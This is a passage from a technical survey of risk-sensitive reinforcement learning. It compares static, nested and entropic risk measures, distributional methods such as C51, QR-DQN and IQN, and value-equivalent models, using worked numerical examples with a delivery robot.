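At each step the agent takes the CVaR of values that are themselves CVaRs. The plan is time-consistent because the starting score is computed from the choices the agent will prefer later. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a theorem that the only time-consistent risk measures are those built by iterating static ones this way.

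Nested CVaR is usually more cautious than static CVaR. Suppose the agent takes two independent steps, each with a 0.5 probability of losing 1, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The total is 0 with probability 0.25, −1 with probability 0.5 and −2 with probability 0.25. Static CVaR averages the worst half of this distribution, which gives (0.25 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−1)) / 0.5 = −1.5. Nested CVaR starts at the second step, where the worst half is a certain loss of 1. Adding this −1 to both outcomes of the first step gives −1 or −2, and the worst half of these is −2, the same value as if both losses were certain.

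The gap grows with the number of chances:

| Chances of losing 1 | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.5 | Nested CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 10 | −5 | −6.23 | −10 |
| 100 | −50 | −53.98 | −100 |

Good and bad luck partly cancel over a long trajectory, so the gap between static CVaR and the mean grows only as the square root of the number of chances. Nested CVaR does not account for this cancellation. With 100 chances, it scores the plan as if the agent will lose every time, which has a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$.

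In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) explain the difference between static and nested CVaR using an adversary who reweights probabilities. Static CVaR limits the adversary to a total factor of $1/\alpha$ over the whole trajectory, while nested CVaR allows that factor again at every step. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 50% chance of a loss, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The static adversary can raise the probability of ten losses from 1/1024 to 1/512, while the nested adversary can double it at every step, which makes ten losses certain.

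A designer could choose a milder $\alpha$ for each step, but the right adjustment depends on the problem. Nested CVaR matches the static score in the table at a level of about 0.80 with ten chances and about 0.93 with a hundred. Dividing the static level of 0.5 evenly over ten steps gives $0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.93$ per step and a score of −5.36, which is less cautious than static CVaR.

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR at the same $\alpha$. When the rewards at different steps are independent, superadditivity guarantees that the nested score is no higher than the static one. When the rewards are dependent, the nested score can be higher. In the reversal example, a planner using nested CVaR takes the gamble because its score at the choice is 0.67, which is better than 0. The nested score for the whole plan is −6.44, which is higher than its static CVaR of −8.33.

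Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent finds out what has happened. With $\alpha = 0.5$ again, a 25% chance of losing 1 scores −0.5 if a single draw decides the outcome. It scores −1 if two successive coin tosses decide it and the agent loses only when both come up tails, although the distribution of returns is the same. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, object to nested measures partly because this dependence makes scores hard to interpret.

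Gagne and Dayan extend their decision tree so that a chain of unlikely events leads to a result of −5, which has a probability of only 0.001 even after the agent has reached the second choice. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each event in the chain is just likely enough to fill the worst tenth of outcomes at its step. The −5 therefore carries all the way back to the start, and the agent accepts a certain −4 to avoid it, even though the −5 barely changes the static score.

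### Tracking the risk level, and why it can fail

Chow and colleagues tried to keep static CVaR while replacing the remaining target by a more convenient number. In the reversal example, the matching level changed from 0.75 at the start to 0.5 at the choice. Their method makes this changing level $y$ part of the state. Written for returns, the recursion is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \xi(s')\, V\big(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big\}$$

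The adversary chooses the weights $\xi(s')$, which lie between 0 and $1/y$ and average 1. A next state with a high weight contributes a larger share of its outcomes to the tail, so its level goes up. In the reversal example, the −10 branch gets a weight of 4/3 and a new level of 1, and the choice gets a weight of 2/3 and a level of 0.5. The recursion gives the correct answer, −6.67.

The level stays between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than an unbounded target. One calculation also covers all starting levels. Chow and colleagues planned routes on a grid with thousands of states and claimed that the recursion finds the best possible policy. Several later papers adopted the recursion.

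Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the claim is false in general, however fine the grid of levels. Their counterexample has a single decision and $\alpha = 0.5$. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability:

- In state 2 it receives 10.
- In state 1 it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

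If the agent plans to take the sure 0, the worst half of its returns are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, its CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The true optimum is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The error comes from the order of moves. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy, and CVaR then averages the worst half of the resulting returns. In the recursion, the adversary sets the weights first and the agent replies to them. If the adversary puts all the weight on state 1, the level there becomes 1 and the agent replies with the gamble, which averages 40. The adversary avoids this reply by putting a weight of 0.6 on state 1 and 0.4 on state 2, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, a value that no policy achieves.

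The overestimate can also lead to a bad decision. At those weights the level in state 1 is 0.6, and the sure 0 and the gamble both score 0. A planner that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble reports a CVaR of 4, but the true value is −14. Overestimating is the wrong way to err for a method meant to prevent disasters. The counterexample doesn't show how large the error is in typical problems, but a user can't treat the reported value as a guarantee.

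Hau and colleagues also show when tracking the level remains valid. It gives the correct CVaR of a fixed policy, because the agent doesn't choose actions in response to the levels, and they suspect that this is why the problem with choosing a policy went unnoticed. For EVaR, an earlier version of the method fails even for a fixed policy. They correct it for that case, but it still fails when the agent has to choose its actions. For VaR, a similar recursion finds the best policy because it maximises over the levels instead of minimising, so it doesn't matter whether the levels or the actions are chosen first. Methods that track the return accumulated so far, such as Bäuerle and Ott's, are unaffected.

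Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long term sequential decision making under risk*, take a different approach to the gap between evaluating a policy and finding the best one. They consider rank-dependent objectives, which weight each return according to its place in the order from worst to best and can express either caution or a taste for risk. Their method, ERQDP, judges plans from the start and has a fixed number of steps to plan for. It runs in a loop:

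1. Solve a simpler substitute problem, built from ranks and quantiles, by backward planning.
2. Compute the whole return distribution of the resulting policy on a grid of possible returns, with a known limit on the rounding error.
3. Refine the substitute problem, and report an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable score.

The bounds are the main advantage over the method of Chow and colleagues. The gap between them shows how far the policy can be from optimal, and when they meet, the policy is optimal up to the precision of the grid. In tests on benchmark problems, ERQDP either certified its solutions or reported the remaining gap. It doesn't need to list every possible future or use random sampling.

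### When entropic risk needs no extra memory

Entropic risk avoids the conflict between static and nested objectives. Without discounting, a first reward $r$ and a later return $G'$ give

$$E\big[e^{-\beta(r + G')}\big] = e^{-\beta r}\, E\big[e^{-\beta G'}\big]$$

for a known $r$. Rewards already collected multiply the score of every remaining option by the same positive factor, so they can't change the agent's ranking. If the two fair chances of losing 1 come with $\beta = 1$, each has an entropic risk of −0.62. The pair scores −1.24, whether the planner works step by step or looks at the total. According to Su and colleagues, entropic risk, with the mean as its limiting case, is the only measure with the tower property among those that depend on the return distribution alone.

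Discounting shrinks the agent's effective $\beta$ over time. The later return enters as $\gamma G'$, so the effective $\beta$ falls to $\beta\gamma$ at the next step and to $\beta\gamma^k$ after $k$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.035 after ten steps. The best action in a given state can therefore change over time, so the best policy must depend on the time step as well as the state.

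Su and colleagues remove the discount factor and maximise the undiscounted total reward. They assume that the process is transient, meaning it eventually ends under every stationary policy. They prove that if the optimal exponential value is also finite, some stationary policy is optimal for entropic risk. The result also holds for EVaR, because EVaR is an optimisation over $\beta$. The agent chooses $\beta$ at the start and then follows the stationary policy for that $\beta$. Unlike much earlier work, their proof allows a mixture of positive and negative rewards.

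They summarise what an optimal policy may need to know under each measure:

| Risk measure | Discounted return | Undiscounted total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | current state | current state |
| Nested CVaR | current state | current state |
| Entropic risk | current state and time | current state |
| EVaR | current state and time | current state |
| Static VaR and CVaR | history | history |

For static CVaR, the remaining target is enough to represent the history.

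Dropping the discount factor changes the problem. Discounting by 0.9 gives the same average return as a 10% chance of stopping after each step, but the risk is very different. For example, if an agent receives a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is always −10, so its entropic risk is −10 at every $\beta$. With random stopping instead of discounting, the average return is still −10, but the entropic risk is −13.4 at $\beta = 0.05$ and minus infinity once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.105. Su and colleagues therefore advise against using a discount factor to represent random stopping when the objective is risk-averse.

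### Arguments for each objective

Static CVaR measures what the designer usually cares about, and anyone with a record of past trips can check the score. Two plans with the same distribution of returns always get the same score. Static CVaR also gives the adversary a total budget for the whole trajectory, which is easier to justify than a budget renewed at every step because it's rarely plausible that the model is wrong in the worst way at every step.

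Against static CVaR, an agent deep in trouble may take risks that look reckless to anyone who sees only its present situation. Gagne and Dayan illustrate this with a grid in which leaving on the right returns 3, leaving on the left returns −2 and falling off the bottom returns −15. Moves to the right are twice as likely to slip downwards as moves to the left. At $\alpha = 0.18$, they compared an agent committed to static CVaR from the start, one that uses nested CVaR, and one that applies CVaR at the same $\alpha$ afresh to the remaining return at every step:

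| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Static, committed at the start | heads right everywhere, even next to the bottom edge |
| CVaR applied afresh at each step | sets out to the right, turns back if it slips down |
| Nested | heads left from the start |

If the committed agent had started in the bottom row with the same $\alpha$, it would have gone left. It goes right from that row only to improve its score measured from the top corner, where it started. Gagne and Dayan computed its policy with the method of Chow and colleagues, so the policy may not be exactly optimal, but the remaining target gives the same reason for becoming less cautious after bad luck.

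Nested CVaR suits a designer who wants the agent to be careful in every state, whatever has happened before. The agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards, and an operator who takes over halfway will agree with the rest of the plan. However, $\alpha$ no longer corresponds to a fraction of trips, and a plan's score can change if the same trip is divided into more steps. Over long horizons, the agent may refuse useful work because of a very unlikely chain of events.

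Entropic risk is time-consistent and depends only on the return distribution, but the effect of a given $\beta$ varies with the scale of the rewards. EVaR avoids this problem, but an agent that chose a new $\beta$ partway through a trajectory could reverse its plan.

Some methods compromise between static optimality and time consistency. *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility* treats a plan's score as evaluated at the start and the agent's later incentive to deviate from it as two separate objectives, and searches for a strategy that limits the regret on both.

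The choice affects tree search, which normally restarts from the current state after every action. If each new search applies the original $\alpha$ to the remaining return, the agent behaves like the one that turns back on the grid, and maximises neither static nor nested CVaR. To maximise static CVaR, it has to pass the remaining target from one search to the next.

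## Learning the distribution of returns

To compute the CVaR or the average shortfall of an unfinished trip, an agent needs to know how the rest of the trip might go. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole distribution of the remaining return instead of its mean.

### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $G(s,a)$ be the random return after action $a$ in state $s$, when the agent follows a given policy afterwards. It satisfies

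$$G(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma\, G(S', A')$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S'$ the next state and $A'$ the action that the policy takes there, all of them random. The $D$ above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. They needn't be the same number on any particular trip, just as two fair dice share a distribution but usually show different faces.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, note that the right-hand side combines three sources of randomness: the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on. Computing it involves scaling each later distribution by $\gamma$, shifting it by the reward, and mixing the results according to the probabilities of the next states.

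Take the fast route from the section on CVaR, which returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −60 with probability 0.02. Suppose the robot must first load the parcel, at a cost of 1 point, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One morning in ten the fast route is closed and the robot has to take the safe route, which returns 8. Before loading, its return is

- 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882,
- 0.9 × (−60) − 1 = −55 with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018,
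- 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2 with probability 0.1.

The ordinary Bellman equation would pass back only the mean, 6.69.

For a fixed policy, applying the equation repeatedly converges to the true distribution from any starting guess. If the agent keeps switching to the action with the highest mean, the means still converge but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions that both have a mean return of 0. One always returns 0 and the other returns +1 or −1 with equal chance. Under some tie-breaking rules, the distribution one step earlier alternates between the two forever. The mean stays at 0, so a risk-neutral agent is unaffected, but the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ alternates between 0 and −1.

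A learning agent sees one transition at a time and has to use its current estimate of the return distribution at the next state. It also needs a finite description of the distribution, and the three best-known methods differ mainly in the description they use.

### Fixed bins: C51

C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues introduced, describes the distribution by a row of evenly spaced returns, or bins, between a minimum and a maximum that the designer chooses. The name refers to the usual number of bins, 51. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and one training step goes as follows:

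1. Take an observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$. Pick the next action $a'$ that has the highest mean according to the network.
2. Move every bin value $z$ to $r + \gamma z$, and clip the result to the permitted range.
3. Most moved values now fall between two bins. Split the probability of each between its two neighbours, giving more to the nearer one. This step is the projection.
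4. Adjust the network so that its probabilities for $(s,a)$ move closer to the projected ones, with the same cross-entropy loss that image classifiers use.

Suppose the bins run from −60 to 10 in steps of 10, and the robot loads its parcel on a morning when the fast route is open. The moved values are 8 and −55. The projection sends 80% of the probability at 8 to bin 10 and 20% to bin 0, and splits the probability at −55 evenly between bins −60 and −50. The mean stays at 6.74. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the projection preserves the mean if all returns lie within the range of the bins.

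The projection widens the distribution, which lowers CVaR, so the error is on the cautious side. In the example, the true CVaR at 5% is −17.2 and the projected CVaR is −22. With 51 bins over the same range, the projected CVaR is −17.7.

Clipping, by contrast, understates the risk. If the designer sets the minimum return at −20 because ordinary trips never fall below it, the network records the accident on the fast route as −20, and the route's CVaR at 5% rises from −18 to −2. To set the minimum correctly, the designer has to know how bad an accident can be before the agent has had one.

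### Learned quantiles: QR-DQN

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed the arrangement in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their method, QR-DQN, gives each of $N$ returns the same probability, $1/N$, and the network learns where to place them, so the designer doesn't have to set a range. Return number $i$ estimates the quantile at the midpoint $u_i = (i - 0.5)/N$. Ten returns, for example, estimate the quantiles at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

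To learn the quantile at level $u$, the network compares its estimate $\theta$ with a sampled target $x = r + \gamma g'$, where $g'$ is one of the returns that the network predicts for the next state. With $\delta = x - \theta$, the quantile-regression loss is

$$L_u(\delta) = \begin{cases} u\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ (1-u)\,|\delta| & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

At $u = 0.05$, an estimate that is 1 point too high costs 0.95 and one that is 1 point too low costs 0.05. The average loss is smallest when 5% of the targets lie below the estimate, which is what a 5% quantile means. For a table of estimates with learning rate $\eta$, the update is

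$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(u - \mathbf{1}\{x < \theta\}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x < \theta\}$ is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the estimate of the 5% quantile of the fast route's return is 4, and $\eta = 0.1$. An ordinary delivery gives a target of 10 and moves the estimate up by 0.1 × 0.05, to 4.005. An accident gives a target of −60 and moves it down by 0.1 × 0.95, to 3.905. The step size doesn't depend on how far away the target is. Since only 2% of targets come from accidents, the estimate rises by 0.003 per update on average and ends up at 10, the correct value.

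The 1% quantile should end up at −60. An estimate that starts at 10 falls by only 0.001 per update on average, so it needs about 70,000 updates, including about 1,400 accidents, to get there. Step sizes differ in neural networks, but all the downward movement still has to come from the rare accidents.

QR-DQN applies the loss to every pairing of an estimate for $(s,a)$ with a target from the next state. For Atari games, it uses 200 quantiles and a smoothed loss that squares errors smaller than 1.

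### Any quantile on request: IQN

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced IQN, a network that takes a state and any quantile level $u$ between 0 and 1 as input and outputs the $u$-quantile of the return for every action. IQN converts $u$ into 64 cosines, $\cos(\pi i u)$ for $i = 0, \dots, 63$, passes them through a small learned layer, and multiplies the result by the features it extracts from the screen.

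Training draws random quantile levels for the estimates and for the targets, and applies a smoothed quantile loss to every pair of estimate and target. In tests on six games, eight levels on each side gave most of the long-term benefit. The accuracy of the distribution depends on the network's size and training, not on a fixed number of quantiles.

### Reading CVaR from each representation

To average the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns using bins, one takes probability from the lowest bin upward until the total reaches $\alpha$, using only as much of the last bin as needed. One then multiplies each bin's return by the probability taken from it, adds the products, and divides by $\alpha$. For the fast route at $\alpha = 5\%$, a perfectly trained C51 network with bins at −60 and 10 gives the correct value, −18.

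With $N$ evenly weighted quantiles, CVaR is the average of the lowest $\alpha N$ of them. Ten quantiles miss the accident on the fast route because the lowest midpoint is 5% and the accident has a probability of 2%. All ten quantiles equal 10, so the route looks like a guaranteed return of 10, and a planner using this distribution prefers it to the safe route at every $\alpha$.

To catch the accident, the lowest midpoint $0.5/N$ must be below 0.02, which takes at least 26 quantiles. (With 25 the midpoint is exactly 2%, and every value between −60 and 10 gives the same loss.) Catching the accident is still not the same as weighing it correctly:

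| Number of quantiles | Lowest midpoint | Probability of the accident in the learned distribution | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 26 | 1.92% | 3.85% | 7.31 | −43.8 |
| 50 | 1% | 2% | 8.6 | −18 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 2% | 8.6 | −18 |

These figures assume perfect training. With 26 quantiles, the one that represents the accident gives it nearly double its true probability, so even a risk-neutral robot would refuse the route. With $N$ quantiles, the learned probability of the accident can be off by up to $1/(2N)$. The network therefore needs more than 5,000 quantiles to represent an accident with a probability of 0.0001, and QR-DQN, which uses 200, misses it.

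To estimate CVaR with IQN, the agent draws $u$ between 0 and $\alpha$ instead of between 0 and 1, then averages the outputs. For the fast route at $\alpha = 0.05$, two draws in five fall below 0.02 and return −60, so the average is again −18. With 32 draws, the number Dabney and colleagues used to choose actions, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 6 points.

IQN has no lowest midpoint, but very small levels are still hard for it. An accident with probability 0.0001 requires the output to jump from −60 to 10 at $u = 0.0001$. None of the 64 cosines changes by more than 0.0002 between $u = 0$ and that level, so the network receives almost the same input on both sides of the jump. Only one training level in 10,000 falls below $u = 0.0001$.

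### How accurate the tails are

Dabney and colleagues tested a tabular version of QR-DQN's learning rule in a windy two-room grid where a tenth of moves went in a random direction. They trained 32 quantiles over 10,000 episodes and compared the result with 1,000 simulated returns. The error, measured as the 1-Wasserstein distance (the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles), shrank during training. But this distance can be small even when the learned distribution omits a rare accident. If the fast route has an accident probability of 0.0001 and the learned distribution leaves the accident out, the distance is only 0.0001 × 70 = 0.007. A sample of 1,000 trips would also contain no accident about 90% of the time, so the comparison would usually not reveal the omission.

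Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, measured the error in CVaR itself, though for a different kind of estimate. They estimated a distribution of costs by placing a smooth bump on every observed cost, then compared its CVaR with the true value at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution. The estimate improved with more samples, but they warn that adding samples may not make the distribution much more accurate. One likely reason is that they fixed the width of the bumps at 0.3 for data between 0 and 1, which blurs the distribution however many samples are used. In simulation, their robot learner, which adds a CVaR penalty to the quantile loss, had fewer collisions than risk-neutral methods, but its tail estimate could still be inaccurate.

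The results that made distributional learning popular measured average scores rather than how well agents avoid rare catastrophes. The IQN paper lists median scores across 57 Atari games, as a percentage of a human tester's score, of 79% for DQN (the standard agent, which learns only means), 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. All these agents chose actions by the mean, and MuZero later scored far higher. Dabney and colleagues, who introduced IQN, also trained risk-averse versions of it on six games. These did better on Asterix and Assault, but the version with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ did worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. These scores were also averages, and the gains may have come from caution keeping the player alive longer.

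### Why the best CVaR at each step is not enough

C51 and QR-DQN learn a distribution of returns but choose the action with the highest mean. The risk-averse version of IQN chooses the action with the highest CVaR in each state, and uses the same rule to choose the next action when computing training targets. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that this rule can produce a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

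Their counterexamples come down to a simple game, here with numbers filled in. A player draws for a prize of 1 and has a 70% chance of winning. A player who loses may draw once more at the same odds. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a single draw has a CVaR of 0, because it fails 30% of the time. The two draws together fail only 9% of the time, so their static CVaR is (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 1) / 0.2 = 0.55. Now offer the player a sure 0.01 instead, either before the game or after a lost first draw:

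| Agent | Offer made before the game | Offer made after a lost draw |
|---|---|---|
| Best static CVaR | plays | draws again |
| Best nested CVaR | takes the 0.01 | takes the 0.01 |
| Highest CVaR at each step | plays | takes the 0.01 |

When the offer comes before the game, an agent using the per-step rule evaluates the full distribution and plays, which is wrong for nested CVaR. When the offer comes after a lost draw, the agent applies $\alpha = 0.2$ again to the returns still possible and accepts the 0.01. Measured from the start, this policy has a static CVaR of 0.01, although 0.55 was available. More memory would not help, because the best policy in each case depends only on the current state. The agent fails because it learns the full distribution, as static CVaR requires, but makes its later choices at the wrong risk level. This is the same time inconsistency as in the agent that turned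 back in Gagne and Dayan's grid.

### A running target, and the replies to it

Lim and Malik correct the rule by giving the agent Bäuerle and Ott's remaining target:

1. At the start, choose the action with the highest CVaR, and set the target $t$ to the $\alpha$-quantile of its return.
2. After each reward, update the target by Bäuerle and Ott's formula.
3. In every later state, choose the action with the smallest average shortfall below $t$. With $N$ learned quantiles $\theta_i$, this is the mean of $\max(t - \theta_i, 0)$.

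Training uses the same rule to choose the next action. The network still stores only one distribution for each state and action, not one for every possible target, so it needs much less data. However, a single distribution is generally enough only if the best action in a state doesn't change with the target. For such tasks, and under some further conditions, Lim and Malik prove that the distributions of the best policy are a fixed point of the new rule, meaning that once the agent has learned them, further updates leave them unchanged. They leave open whether the agent will reach these distributions from other starting points.

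In the drawing game, if the agent has already learned to draw again after a loss, the 20% quantile at the start is 1, so the target is $t = 1$. After a lost draw, drawing again falls short of this target by 0.3 on average and the sure 0.01 falls short by 0.99, so the agent correctly draws again. But if it has first learned to take the 0.01, the 20% quantile and the target are both 0.01. The sure option then meets the target exactly, while drawing again falls short by 0.003 on average. The agent keeps taking the 0.01, so the wrong policy is also a fixed point.

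Lim and Malik found that the correction helped in practice. They tested three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best fixed policy always takes the reward with the higher mean when $\alpha$ is above about 0.63, but at the last choice the per-step rule selects the safer reward up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.83 because it ignores earlier rewards. The corrected agent did better at every $\alpha$ they tested. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, both on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019, with the largest gains at low $\alpha$. In the Atari game Asterix, the per-step rule had a lower CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ than a risk-neutral agent after 30 million steps of training.

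Other tests were less favourable. The 2022 paper *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* compared distributional agents with a policy-gradient method that directly adjusts the policy to raise the CVaR of whole trajectories. The per-step rule produced a noisy policy with worse returns than the policy-gradient method, and a valid distributional version only matched that method.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that Lim and Malik do not prove convergence, handle only CVaR, and take the target from a learned distribution that may be wrong. The drawing game supports the last objection. The paper proposes an alternative, TQL, and claims that it converges under all kinds of risk measures and performs better in the paper's own experiments. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) adds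 that the corrected rule's behaviour is generally unknown while the policy is not yet optimal, as is the case for most of training.

A running target can also serve spectral measures. For the mix of mean and CVaR, the maximisation form becomes

$$\max_t\; E\Big[(1-\lambda)\,G + \lambda\Big(t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(t - G,\,0)\Big)\Big]$$

For a fixed $t$ this is again an ordinary average. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, each point of return is worth 10.5 below the target and 0.5 above it. The agent therefore still tries to raise its average return once it is safely past its target, unlike one that maximises CVaR alone. A mixture of several CVaR levels needs one target per level, and the agent updates each by the same formula.

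*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) criticises a new distributional Bellman operator for static risks because it inherits the sparse rewards of Bäuerle and Ott's approach. With a running target, the agent gets feedback only once, when the trajectory ends and it learns its shortfall. The paper also notes that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that depend only on the current state, which can't always reach the best static CVaR.

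## What a learned model must preserve

A planner that searches inside a learned model can't guard against an accident that the model leaves out. Yet a model of a complicated world has to leave out a great deal, and MuZero's training keeps only what helps predict rewards, average returns and good actions.

### Value equivalence

A delivery robot can plan well with a model that ignores the colour of parked cars. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) formalised this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates, meaning the same average of the reward plus the discounted next value. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to get these updates right instead of reproducing the environment.

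*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) asks for more. The model $m$ must give every policy the right average return from every state:

$$V^\pi_m(s) = V^\pi(s) \quad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } s$$

A policy with the best average in such a model also has the best average in the real environment, because every policy scores the same in both.

The fast route returns 10 with probability 0.98 and −60 with probability 0.02. If the model replaces this with a sure 8.6, every policy keeps its mean, so the model is still properly value equivalent. But the route's CVaR at 5% rises from −18 to 8.6, and it stays at 8.6 however small $\alpha$ is. A planner using CVaR with this model will therefore always choose the fast route over the safe one, which returns 8.

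*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that this failure is general. Suppose two actions lead to return distributions with the same mean, but a risk measure scores them differently. A model that replaces each distribution with its mean is properly value equivalent, but it assigns both actions the same value, so the worse one also counts as optimal. A risk measure is therefore safe in every such model only if it is an increasing function of the mean.

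They also show how large the loss can be. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ chooses at every step between a sure 0 and a fair bet that pays +1 or −1. If it always bets, its return is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, with a CVaR of $-2(1-\alpha)$. A model that pays 0 for both actions keeps every mean. For CVaR and rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$, the bound in Kastner and colleagues' first version gives a possible loss of at least

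$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the agent in the example can lose 1.9 points, almost as much as the worst possible return. The result guarantees that some problem has a loss this large, but it doesn't describe typical problems. The two actions in the betting example are also tied in the model, so a lucky tie-break would avoid the loss. The delivery routes aren't tied, because 8.6 is higher than 8, so a tie-break wouldn't help there.

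### Matching distributions, or parts of them

One remedy is to require the model to match the environment's return distribution for every policy. Kastner and colleagues call this proper distribution equivalence and prove that, for any risk measure, a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment. Their theorem covers only stationary policies, but achieving the best static CVaR may require a policy whose actions also depend on how much return it still needs to reach a target.

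In practice, an agent can't learn such a model exactly. It stores each return distribution as a limited set of bins or quantiles and has to project every Bellman update back onto that set, so it can only compare projected distributions.

The practical version requires the model to get only a list of statistics, chosen by the designer, right for every policy. If the list contains only the mean, this requirement is value equivalence. Kastner and colleagues prove that if a risk measure is a weighted sum of the statistics plus a constant, a policy that is optimal in the model under that measure is also optimal in the environment. The argument extends to any risk measure computable from the statistics. For example, the averages of $G$ and $G^2$ are enough to compute the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

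They are not enough for CVaR:

| Model of the fast route | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.98, −60 otherwise (correct) | 8.6 | 9.8 | −18 |
| 8.6 for certain | 8.6 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 7.2 with probability 0.98, 77.2 otherwise | 8.6 | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The last model replaces the accident with a rare, large gain but keeps the same mean and variance. If the safe route returned 7 instead of 8, the robot would take the fast one.

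Quantiles work better for CVaR, but a state's quantiles can't be computed exactly from the quantiles at the next states, so every backup adds some error. Moments, the averages of $G$, $G^2$, $G^3$ and so on, can be backed up exactly. Kastner and colleagues show that, among statistics that are averages of some function of the return, no set that can be backed up exactly supports more risk measures than the same number of moments. A designer who wants CVaR therefore has to accept an approximation.

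To train a model on a small problem, they compute the true statistics $s^\pi$ of many policies and penalise the model for changing them:

$$L(m) = \sum_\pi \big\| s^\pi - (T^\pi_m)^k s^\pi \big\|^2$$

$T^\pi_m$ is one Bellman update of the statistics through the model, repeated $k$ times. A correct model leaves the true statistics unchanged. For neural networks they use a simpler loss:

$$L(m) = E\Big[\big\| s(x') - s(\tilde x') \big\|^2\Big]$$

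Here $x'$ is the next state in a stored transition, $\tilde x'$ is the model's prediction of it, and $s$ is a learned network that outputs the statistics, such as the quantiles from QR-DQN. The agent then trains on a mixture of real and imagined transitions.

### How well the statistics work in experiments

Kastner and colleagues first compared three kinds of model on grids: a properly value-equivalent model, one that preserves the first two moments, and one fitted by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible. The grids were:

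- Four Rooms, where 20% of moves go in a random direction and certain squares pay a little for a successful move but cost a lot for a slip;
- Windy Cliffs, where a third of moves go in a random direction and a fall costs 1 point;
- Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, where only a third of moves go the intended way.

They trained 20 models of each kind, planned for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ in each, and tested every policy on 1,000 real trajectories. Planning with the two-moment model gave a higher CVaR than planning with the value-equivalent one on all three grids.

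These tests are mild because a slip with a probability of 20% or more is not rare and $\alpha = 0.5$ is not very cautious. The theorem also doesn't cover CVaR with two moments, and training used 1,000 random policies instead of all policies. With four actions on each of 64 squares, Frozen Lake has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ deterministic policies, so the sample may not resemble the cautious policy the planner is searching for. Kastner and colleagues list both gaps as open problems.

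The larger experiment used the stock options on which Lim and Malik had tested their corrected rule. After 10,000 interactions with simulated prices, the agent with the new model had a clearly higher CVaR on real prices, averaged over 10 runs, than Lim and Malik's original agent at every $\alpha$ below about 0.8. An agent with a value-equivalent model did badly at low $\alpha$ with the same amount of data. The new model's lead over a maximum-likelihood model was larger when six irrelevant dimensions were added to the state than when two were. This supports the argument for using limited model capacity to capture the returns. However, an option holder can always decline to exercise, so the task has no catastrophe comparable to losing a robot.

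### Models without chance and models with it

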